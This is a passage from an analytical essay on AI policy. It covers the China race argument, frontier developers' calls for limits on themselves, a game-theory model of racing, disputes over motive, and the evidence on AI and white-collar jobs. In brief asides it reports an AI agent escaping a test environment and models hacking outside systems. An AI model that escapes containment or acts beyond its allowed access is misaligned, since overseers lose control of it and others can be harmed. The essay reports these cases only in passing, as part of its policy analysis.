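The survey is a better test than asking about regulation alone, because the question included the main argument against it. The wording still matters. Strict rules would only "potentially" lose the United States its lead, and Swartz's description of the choice does not say what losing it would involve. A campaign that described Chinese military AI in frightening detail might get a different answer. The result also shows which option respondents preferred, but not how much the issue matters to them. The argument may matter more to officials responsible for national security than to voters.

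The argument holds only if American rules slow American developers enough to change who leads, and Chinese rules don't slow Chinese developers as much. Opponents of regulation often leave out that China regulates AI too. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 on 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks. China had fully adopted three (model registration, labels for AI-generated content and whistleblower protections) and partly adopted several others. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. The comparison is nearly two years old and counts rules without measuring how much they slow developers. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only American companies have to deal with regulators.

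Some American rules would slow American developers much more than others. In April, Sacks predicted that Chinese open models would match Claude Mythos in about six months, which implies a lead of roughly 180 days. Laws like SB 53 would use up very little of that lead, because a developer can publish a safety plan or report an incident while training continues. Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one could use up much more. If all work stopped for the full 90 days, each wait would use half the lead. The real loss would be smaller because engineers could keep working with older models, but it could add up over several generations if Chinese developers did not also wait.

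Abiri would answer that the lead is worth less than it seems, because a country that wins the race by dropping its safeguards is still exposed to accidents with its own systems. This is a good reply to anyone who treats winning as a substitute for safety, but letting a rival government win would still be dangerous. Someone who takes both dangers seriously has to weigh them separately for each rule. Weighed this way, the China argument is a serious objection to slowing down without an agreement with China, but a weak one to making companies report what their models do.

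## Developers who ask for limits on themselves

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the main political fund opposing AI rules. On November 30, 2026, he and Sam Altman published a call for limits on how capable AI may become. The theory that developers are buying impunity does not easily explain why they keep asking for limits, nor does the theory that they want regulatory capture easily explain why Brockman pays to elect opponents of regulation.

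Brockman and Altman's statement was one of several such requests between June and November 2026. The requests differ considerably in what they would require and of whom, and those details are better evidence of motive than the tone of the warnings.

### From testing to pacing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Dario Amodei explains why Anthropic had asked for so little regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws like SB 53. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos's skill at finding security flaws ended that uncertainty. He now wants AI regulated by something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe to fly.

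Under his June proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers would either work for a federal agency or belong to private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

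In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They do not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

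On September 12, Amodei argued that it was time to slow AI development. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Studying the safety of those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also supported the general direction.

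The essay's only immediate commitment was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Limits on speed would need an agreement among companies, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

The White House offered a much lighter kind of coordination on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding," but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei told reporters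 it was only "a start."

On November 30, Amodei set out principles for a binding law. In June he had proposed letting the government block a model's release, and he now suggested letting it block training too. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

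Altman and Brockman's statement the same day was much vaguer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

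OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity would be only a rough guide to danger, because what a model can do also depends on the tools and time a company gives it.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education technologist Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because a duty to prove that safeguards work could be strict if someone independent judged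 the proof, though OpenAI did not propose anyone to do so.

Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, a principle nearly any developer could agree to.

| Request | Who would be bound | Cost to those asking |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Developers above a compute threshold, by law | Testing, and perhaps a blocked release, if Congress acts |
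| Staff statement, July | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| Amodei, September 12 | Anthropic at once, for evaluators; others by agreement or law | Outside scrutiny now, slower progress later |
| White House accord, September 29 | Six companies, voluntarily | Audits, with no legal penalty for skipping them |
| Amodei, November 30 | Frontier developers, by law | A wait between models, and possibly blocked training |
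| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | Companies that agree to shared limits | Unknown until someone sets a limit |
| Hassabis, November 30 | Countries that join a pact | Unknown |

Amodei's proposed wait is the most burdensome of the limits whose effects can be roughly calculated. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and uses each one to build the next. If all that work stopped during the wait, an extra 60 to 90 days per cycle would reduce its output from two models a year to between about 1.3 and 1.5. The handicap would be serious if the company's rivals did not wait, but fairly modest if they all did.

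### Why a company might not slow down alone

Amodei, the staff signatories and OpenAI give much the same reason for wanting shared rules: a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. A simple game-theory model with two companies shows how this could be true.

Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10 units of profit. If they develop AI at the same speed, they earn 5 each. If only one of them races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each company that races also makes an accident more likely, which lowers A's and B's expected profits by 2 units each. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

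| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever company B does, company A earns one unit more by racing than by slowing down. B is in the same position, so both race and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had slowed down. A fine of more than 1 unit for racing would make slowing down more profitable, and both companies should want it. So a company could sincerely ask for regulation for entirely selfish reasons, without trying to hurt its competitors or caring much about the public.

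The result depends on how large the danger is. If each company that raced added more than 3 units of expected harm from accidents, instead of 2, A would do better to slow down even if B kept racing. The argument that no company can slow down alone therefore holds for a developer that considers the danger serious, but not for one that thinks its next model will probably cause a catastrophe. Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow themselves down is fair to any developer that holds the second view and keeps racing.

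Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also argues that a careful company does more good near the front of the field, because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He says this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

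In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this is a poor bargain if even the best company's safety practices are badly inadequate. This seems to me the main disagreement between Anthropic and the safety advocates who criticize it. The game cannot resolve it, because one of the game's assumptions is that A's racing does nothing to make B safer.

In reality, companies can also slow down a little despite competition, though perhaps not as much as Amodei wants. Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, about a quarter of the six-month cycle assumed above. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from a test environment.

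### The competing explanations

AI companies may ask for limits on themselves because they are sincerely alarmed or because it is hard for one company to act alone. Critics have suggested other motives, including protecting a lead, preparing to sell shares, and avoiding harsher rules. These motives can overlap, but each would lead companies to behave somewhat differently.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
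|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Companies give things up before a law makes them, and keep warning when it costs them |
| Nobody can slow down alone | Small voluntary delays, and support for rules that bind every rival |
| Protecting a lead | The leading company asks for the most, and its closest rivals resist |
| Preparing a share offering | Companies warn in ways that suit investors, and lose interest after the sale |
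| Avoiding harsher rules | Companies ask when stricter rules look likely, and ask for weaker ones |

The delays are good evidence of sincere alarm, and so is the mood among staff. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Many of these employees presumably own shares that would lose value if their companies did as they asked.

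The companies' spending is at odds with their calls for limits. Anthropic's November securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. A company can fear its technology and still sign such contracts, but it then needs revenue to pay for them, which limits how much it can afford to slow down.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. Basu notes that the company launched products designed to make AI more independent on the same day it signed the White House accord. During Altman's presentation, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

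Anthropic is asking for the most while it is doing so well, which fits the idea that it is protecting a lead. The support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis fits less well, because they should have resisted rules that locked in a competitor's advantage. They might have expected a slowdown to help them catch up. Amodei's proposed wait could do that, because it would apply first to whichever company first built a much stronger model. Fortune reported that Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies," and the wait matches that description. It could still protect the leading companies as a group if smaller ones had to wait too.

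The timing of Anthropic's share offering is a better test of whether Amodei warned about AI to interest investors. The company began trading on November 19 after raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. If that had been his motive, he could have stopped then, but eleven days later he asked for a stricter law than the one he had sought in June. The offering therefore does not explain his warnings very well, though a newly public company still has to impress investors.

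Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI's decision to delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions" is better evidence, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would reduce its need to sell shares to the public.

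Anthropic's October draft bill is best explained as an attempt to avoid harsher rules. Merchant (2026), who calls the bill "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's account that the government could have blocked a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to authorize and inspect evaluators, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves.

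By November 30, Amodei had moved back toward a stronger law. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that a federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The October draft would have overridden the main state laws. Perhaps the criticism changed Anthropic's mind, or perhaps it is easier to accept stricter rules in an essay than in a bill. Anthropic's response to Representative Trahan's "floor preemption" proposal should help show which explanation is right.

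OpenAI's statement fits an older complaint from Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. She observed that whenever OpenAI called for regulation, it added a qualifier, such as limiting the rules to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold. These qualifiers exempted everything it was already selling. She thought that technology companies supported some rules to prevent bolder ones. A limit on superintelligence could work the same way. But OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that threshold, interpreted strictly, might affect models quite soon.

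The evidence suggests that Anthropic is sincerely alarmed and also unwilling to fall far behind. The October draft is the best reason to doubt this. OpenAI is harder to judge. Brockman could make his position much clearer by asking the fund he helped start to stop opposing candidates who support binding limits.

### Shared suspicion, opposite conclusions

Vice President JD Vance remarked that AI companies were begging to be regulated. VandeHei and Allen also describe the companies as begging, and conclude that "maybe we should believe them." They find the requests striking because most businesses have fought limits on competition. The requests are less surprising under the economist George Stigler's capture theory, which holds that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Alpena News, gives an example that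 fits this theory, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

The example also helps test Amodei's comparison with aviation. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, so capturing it gave existing airlines direct control over who could compete with them. The FAA certifies that aircraft are safe, so it is less useful for keeping competitors out, though expensive certification can still deter them. An AI regulator that only tested models would be more like the FAA.

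Critics on the left and right describe Amodei in similar terms. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* says he wants what all chief executives want, "to write his own rules." A conservative column, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, says more regulation would probably "entrench Anthropic while systematically undermining its competitors." In National Review, Terry says Amodei is asking the government to implement "his own proposed regulations."

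Dave Karpf makes the most detailed case from the left. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes his own warnings but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. The criticism has some force, because public shareholders may make it harder for Anthropic to slow down later. But the money raised by going public also helps Anthropic stay near the front, where Amodei thinks it can do the most good, so the offering fits his stated beliefs even if it doesn't fit a more extreme view of the danger.

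Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned Anthropic salaries from people invested in the company, they would hardly be independent. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earned a fifth of that to end up applying there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

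Amodei's November proposal would address part of this by putting evaluators into law, but it might not settle who pays them. A government could charge developers a fee and hire the evaluators itself, so that companies at least couldn't choose their own. The difference in salaries would remain, as it does in banking.

Karpf wants the government to set and enforce the rules. Like Noah, he does not want developers to write them. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also argues against relying on the industry to regulate itself.

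In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare technology policy to software that programmers have patched too many times. They argue that Congress never passed suitable laws for data brokers, app stores and search engines, all of which AI companies now build on. On this view, a law limited to frontier models would be another patch.

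Sacks and Trump draw the opposite conclusion from a similar suspicion. Trump praised the White House accord as "tremendous self-policing," and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. This position is especially strange for Sacks, because if Anthropic's leaders would exaggerate a danger to gain an advantage, it is not obvious why anyone should trust them to police themselves. He can answer that lawsuits and competition would discipline the companies without giving them a regulator to capture. Critics on the left have a similar problem, since a new agency could end up serving the industry.

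The two sides do agree in opposing the industry's request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, call the request "a ruse." *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Patriot Post, tells the companies, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

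Their suspicion is reasonable, because the payoff table above would look much the same if "slow down" meant "keep prices high." Two companies also do better if both keep prices high, and each is tempted to cheat. But high prices only hurt customers, while slower AI development would make them wait longer for better models and might also protect them from an accident. Congress could allow for this difference by letting companies agree on safety tests and waiting periods with government officials present, while keeping it illegal for them to discuss prices, customers or wages.

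## Job loss as a warning, a sales pitch and a political grievance

Developers mostly justify limits on AI by citing cyberattacks and the loss of human control. Amodei has also warned that AI will take over much paid work. Legislators can treat this forecast as a reason to prepare, investors can use it to estimate how much AI companies might earn, and politicians can present it to voters as a grievance.

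### One forecast and its uses

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The jobs could disappear without unemployment rising that much, since people shut out of office work might find other jobs. The word "bloodbath," now associated with the forecast, comes from the headline and text of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), not from Amodei's quoted remarks.

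Amodei presented the forecast as a warning. He said that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He also suggested a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each paid use of a model, and said this was "obviously" not in his economic interest.

Amodei gave the interview after spending the day on stage promoting Anthropic's technology. A company that says its product can do a junior lawyer's work is also telling law firms that they could save on salaries and investors that it might collect part of the savings. ION Analytics' *Anthropic's white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre*, written after Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, calls the forecast "a terrific sales pitch." Anthropic hoped to take in $55 billion in 2027, which would be almost 9 percent of expected spending on AI software, a large share to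 win from Microsoft and Google, but only 0.7 percent of the world market for professional services. The target looks much easier to reach if Anthropic can replace service firms as well as sell them software.

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was more than $30 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as the whole US economy produces. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, writes that the company reportedly began its estimate with all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output."

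Even if AI could do all that work, Anthropic and its rivals could not earn the full value of the wages, because employers would replace workers only if AI cost less. If it cost half as much, replacing $30 trillion of wages would bring in at most $15 trillion, and competition would probably push the price down further. So far, many employers have saved much less than half. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent.

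The 2025 Axios article also quotes Steve Bannon voicing an early version of the grievance. He said that the entry-level jobs people depend on in their twenties were "going to be eviscerated," and predicted that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Amodei's forecast is useful to a politician with that message because it comes from someone who expects to profit from the change, and who told Axios that the solution would involve "taxes on people like me."

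### How the forecast shifted

By January 2026 Amodei was predicting that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This prediction could come true more easily than his original one, because a disrupted job may still exist, but it was darker in other ways. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* that Amodei now called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work.

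In May, Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic event on financial services, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time, and they become about ten times as productive. A month later, he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss, and that it might be "an intrinsic property of the technology."

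Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggests two reasons for the milder tone in May. New evidence might have changed Amodei's mind, or the darker story might have become too damaging during Anthropic's lawsuit with the Pentagon. Neither explains very well why he went back to the darker story in June. A commercial motive could explain either tone, since banks want to reassure their staff and investors want a large market, so the change in tone is poor evidence of such a motive.

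### The argument that AI will create work

Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, sat beside Amodei at the May event and gave the optimistic case more bluntly. "The capitalist society is very good at recreating jobs," he said, citing agriculture, electricity and the internet. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo bases a similar argument on the work of the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. If AI makes legal services cheaper, more people may hire lawyers, and the profession may grow.

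The argument depends on how much demand increases. If AI doubles each lawyer's output, firms will need more lawyers only if clients buy more than twice as much legal work. In Amodei's example, where each person becomes ten times as productive, demand has to grow tenfold just to keep everyone employed. That might happen with software, but probably not with tax returns. Amodei also pointed out that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so workers might lose their jobs well before the new demand appears.

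Others emphasize national prosperity. Sam Altman wrote in 2024 that a lamplighter who saw the modern world "would think the prosperity all around him was unimaginable." President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that he would soon meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public, and that if they did, "the public will become very rich" (Fortune, 2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos predicted a three-day workweek and more families living on one income, which would make it "difficult to hire people," Fortune reported in October.

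The consulting firm McKinsey offers the most detailed version of the new-jobs story. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations may have to find new ones. Only about one in seven workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Catlin (2026), a co-author, was more confident in a summary for Fortune, *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, writing that the economy "will have more jobs by 2035 than today."

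A shortage of workers could also protect jobs. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, projects that at current immigration levels the US labor force will shrink by 5.9 million people by 2032, largely because of aging. But it expects AI to affect mainly well-paid office work, where shortages will be less of a problem. A country could therefore be short of electricians while accountants are unemployed, and Hiring Lab expects this mismatch to grow.

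Optimists can accept that some people will lose their jobs and still think forecasts of mass unemployment are alarmist. David Sacks has complained of a "panic" about AI in general. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's $30 trillion figure "nonsense" and accused the industry of making "wild proclamations and predictions" to take money from unwitting investors. Amodei denies trying to be a "prophet of doom" and says he wants to give governments and companies time to adapt.

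### What the employment figures show

The strongest recent evidence for the warning comes from a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Its main finding is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers who stopped hiring, not to layoffs. Amodei described a similar process in 2025, in which companies first stop opening new jobs and replacing people who leave, and only later replace existing workers.

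The researchers got the figure of 1.5 million by extending the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. That trend would give about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million. The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. If an economy starts with 30 million such jobs, raising the assumed growth rate from 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent adds about 1.1 million expected jobs after seven years.

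In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier found a gap twice as large. He used data up to February 2026 and a trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in these industries grew by 1.9 percent a year. His trend leaves out the 2008 recession, which the other analysis's longer trend includes. The two analyses also seem to count somewhat different sets of jobs, so the choice of years may not explain the whole difference.

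The size of the gap does not establish its cause. According to Irwin and Brown, the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic-era hiring may have contributed. Levanon thinks the pandemic-hiring explanation is weak because the information sector, which is closest to the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of his gap, and the gap has kept widening when a correction should have faded. Output in these industries has also kept growing, as one would expect if software were doing more of the work. But Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) observes that these sectors started cutting jobs long before advances in AI threatened wider losses.

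Researchers can separate AI from the other causes by comparing workers whose tasks AI can do with those whose tasks it cannot. The Burning Glass study makes a similar comparison using job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. This fits the claim that AI is replacing junior staff, but other changes could have affected the same industries. Two papers that Axios (2026) described in June suggest that remote work explains much of young people's trouble finding office jobs.

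In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. Overall unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and McCrory does not expect AI to raise it noticeably by mid-2027. He argues that AI's abilities are too uneven to replace whole jobs, since there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list for which Claude handles every task.

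McCrory and the Burning Glass researchers could both be right. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in the data, so they would probably be missing from a comparison of workers more and less exposed to AI. McCrory acknowledges that hiring of young people has softened in the most exposed jobs.

These researchers have interests too. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US exists to help workers through the disruption the study describes, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. McCrory's finding is more credible because it contradicts his employer's best-known forecast, but it also helps his employer, which sells AI to other employers. Neither interest matters much when others can check the calculation against public employment data,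 as they can with Levanon's method.

The evidence supports a narrower warning than the one Amodei gave in 2025. Unemployment would have to rise by 5.8 percentage points to reach 10 percent, or by roughly ten million people in a labor force of about 170 million. Even if AI had caused all 1.5 million missing jobs and each had left someone unemployed, they would account for less than one point. But the period Amodei's forecast covers doesn't end for more than three years, and the models that worry him most came out in 2026. A slowdown in hiring would also take time to show up in the unemployment rate. It is too early to call the forecast false, and the claim that AI has had no effect on office jobs already looks doubtful for people starting their careers.

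### How voters respond

Politicians were slow to take up the grievance. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that parties in Europe and the United States had said little about AI or automation in their platforms or on social media. To find out whether the parties were missing an opportunity, they ran a preregistered experiment in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent said they would sign a petition on the subject.

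The other participants each read one of three statements from an invented politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
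|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to act themselves. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to mobilize. Battiston and colleagues therefore generalize a little too far when they conclude that politicizing AI reduces this willingness, which may explain why parties avoided the subject. Signing a petition is also a small commitment, and only about 3 percent of participants went on to sign one on Change.org. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

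The experiment took place before Amodei's 2025 forecast and before the recent decline in office jobs had received much attention. The drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs, and there are probably fewer of them now. Politicians now talk about job losses too. Trump has talked of "giving back." According to SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, co-chair a task force on AI and the workforce. Populists in both parties have gone further and tied job losses to the wealth of AI companies' owners.

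People can want help for workers without fearing for their own jobs. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. All of them did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

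Haslberger and colleagues predicted that using AI would make people more afraid of losing their jobs, and that this fear would lead them to support a stronger safety net. Instead, people who used ChatGPT felt no more at risk, liked AI better, and were less likely to want government limits on it. Yet they supported more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers think participants expected to benefit personally but worried about other people. This seems plausible, but they worked out the explanation after registering their predictions, so it needs a new test. ChatGPT in 2023 also needed a person to direct each step, and someone who watched a current agent finish a whole day's work might be less confident.

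### Remedies for different forecasts

Each proposed remedy depends on an assumption about what AI will do to work.

| Remedy | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Programs run by RAISE US | Other jobs exist and workers can qualify for them |
| Taxes on AI companies | Amodei's 3 percent token tax | AI revenue grows as jobs disappear |
| Public ownership stakes | Savings accounts that can hold shares in AI companies | Much of the gain goes to shareholders |
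| Limits on deployment | Incentives for employers to replace workers gradually | People can adapt if they have more time |
| No action | Leaving adjustment to employers and workers | New demand for labor arrives soon enough |

Retraining appeals to both parties because it fits both the optimistic story about AI and a mild version of the warning about job loss. RAISE US, founded by the Democrat Gina Raimondo and the Republican Eric Holcomb, is starting in four states and has more than $500 million. That is about $45 for each of the 11 million workers who McKinsey thinks may need a new occupation, which is enough to test programs but not to pay for a national one. Raimondo has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will respond adequately, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

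The federal record gives her some reason for doubt. Dimon said that aid for workers who lost jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement failed because it was too hard to get. Training alone may not be enough, since Ramírez and colleagues found that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. A former bookkeeper who trains as a medical technician may still need a license to work as one.

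A tax on AI companies would raise the most money when people needed it most. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July 2026, and at that rate a 3 percent token tax would collect about $2 billion a year from the company. Axios suggested that the tax could eventually raise trillions. But to raise $1 trillion in a single year, AI companies would need about $33 trillion in revenue, which is more than the size of the market Anthropic reportedly planned to describe to investors. If AI replaced only a modest amount of work, the tax would do little harm, but it could not pay for a basic income.

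Public ownership would give people part of the profits directly. In the economic framework it published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic proposes letting publicly supported savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies, and considers sovereign wealth funds if unemployment becomes extreme. Public ownership could spread the gains widely, but it would also give the government and millions of voters a financial reason to oppose rules that reduced AI companies' profits.

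Limits on deployment conflict most directly with the sales pitch, because employers buy AI partly to save on labor. In its framework, Anthropic asks policymakers to consider slowing the rollout if unemployment reaches about 10 percent, with incentives for companies to cut jobs gradually. At 5 percent, it proposes milder incentives to keep and retrain workers. These proposals are some evidence that Anthropic means its warning, since replacing workers more slowly would presumably reduce its sales. But the public would pay for the incentives, and the company does not propose to refuse customers who want to cut staff.

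The framework organizes its remedies by the unemployment rate, which could mislead if employers reduce hiring without laying people off. Young people who stay in school or settle for part-time work may not count as unemployed. Anthropic recognizes this and says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the workforce. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would instead start from the goal of full employment. He wants the government to maintain it by using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments, partly because workers can demand better wages when jobs are plentiful.

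McCrory's findings are the best argument for doing nothing yet, since a large program could be expensive and might solve the wrong problem if remote work or interest rates caused the decline in hiring. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the size of the losses does not justify failing to help workers now. This argument is most convincing for measures whose cost rises and falls with job losses. Wage insurance, which Amodei supports, would replace part of the lost pay when people lose a job and have to take a lower-paying one. Few people will claim it if the optimists are right. It would not help graduates who can't find a first job.

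## Populist accounts of AI on the left and the right

Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both expect AI to destroy jobs on a large scale, and both think a few very rich men are pushing it for their own benefit. They object to those men's power as much as to the job losses. Political scientists would call these accounts populist, although journalists often use the word more loosely to mean popular with voters.

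### What makes an account populist

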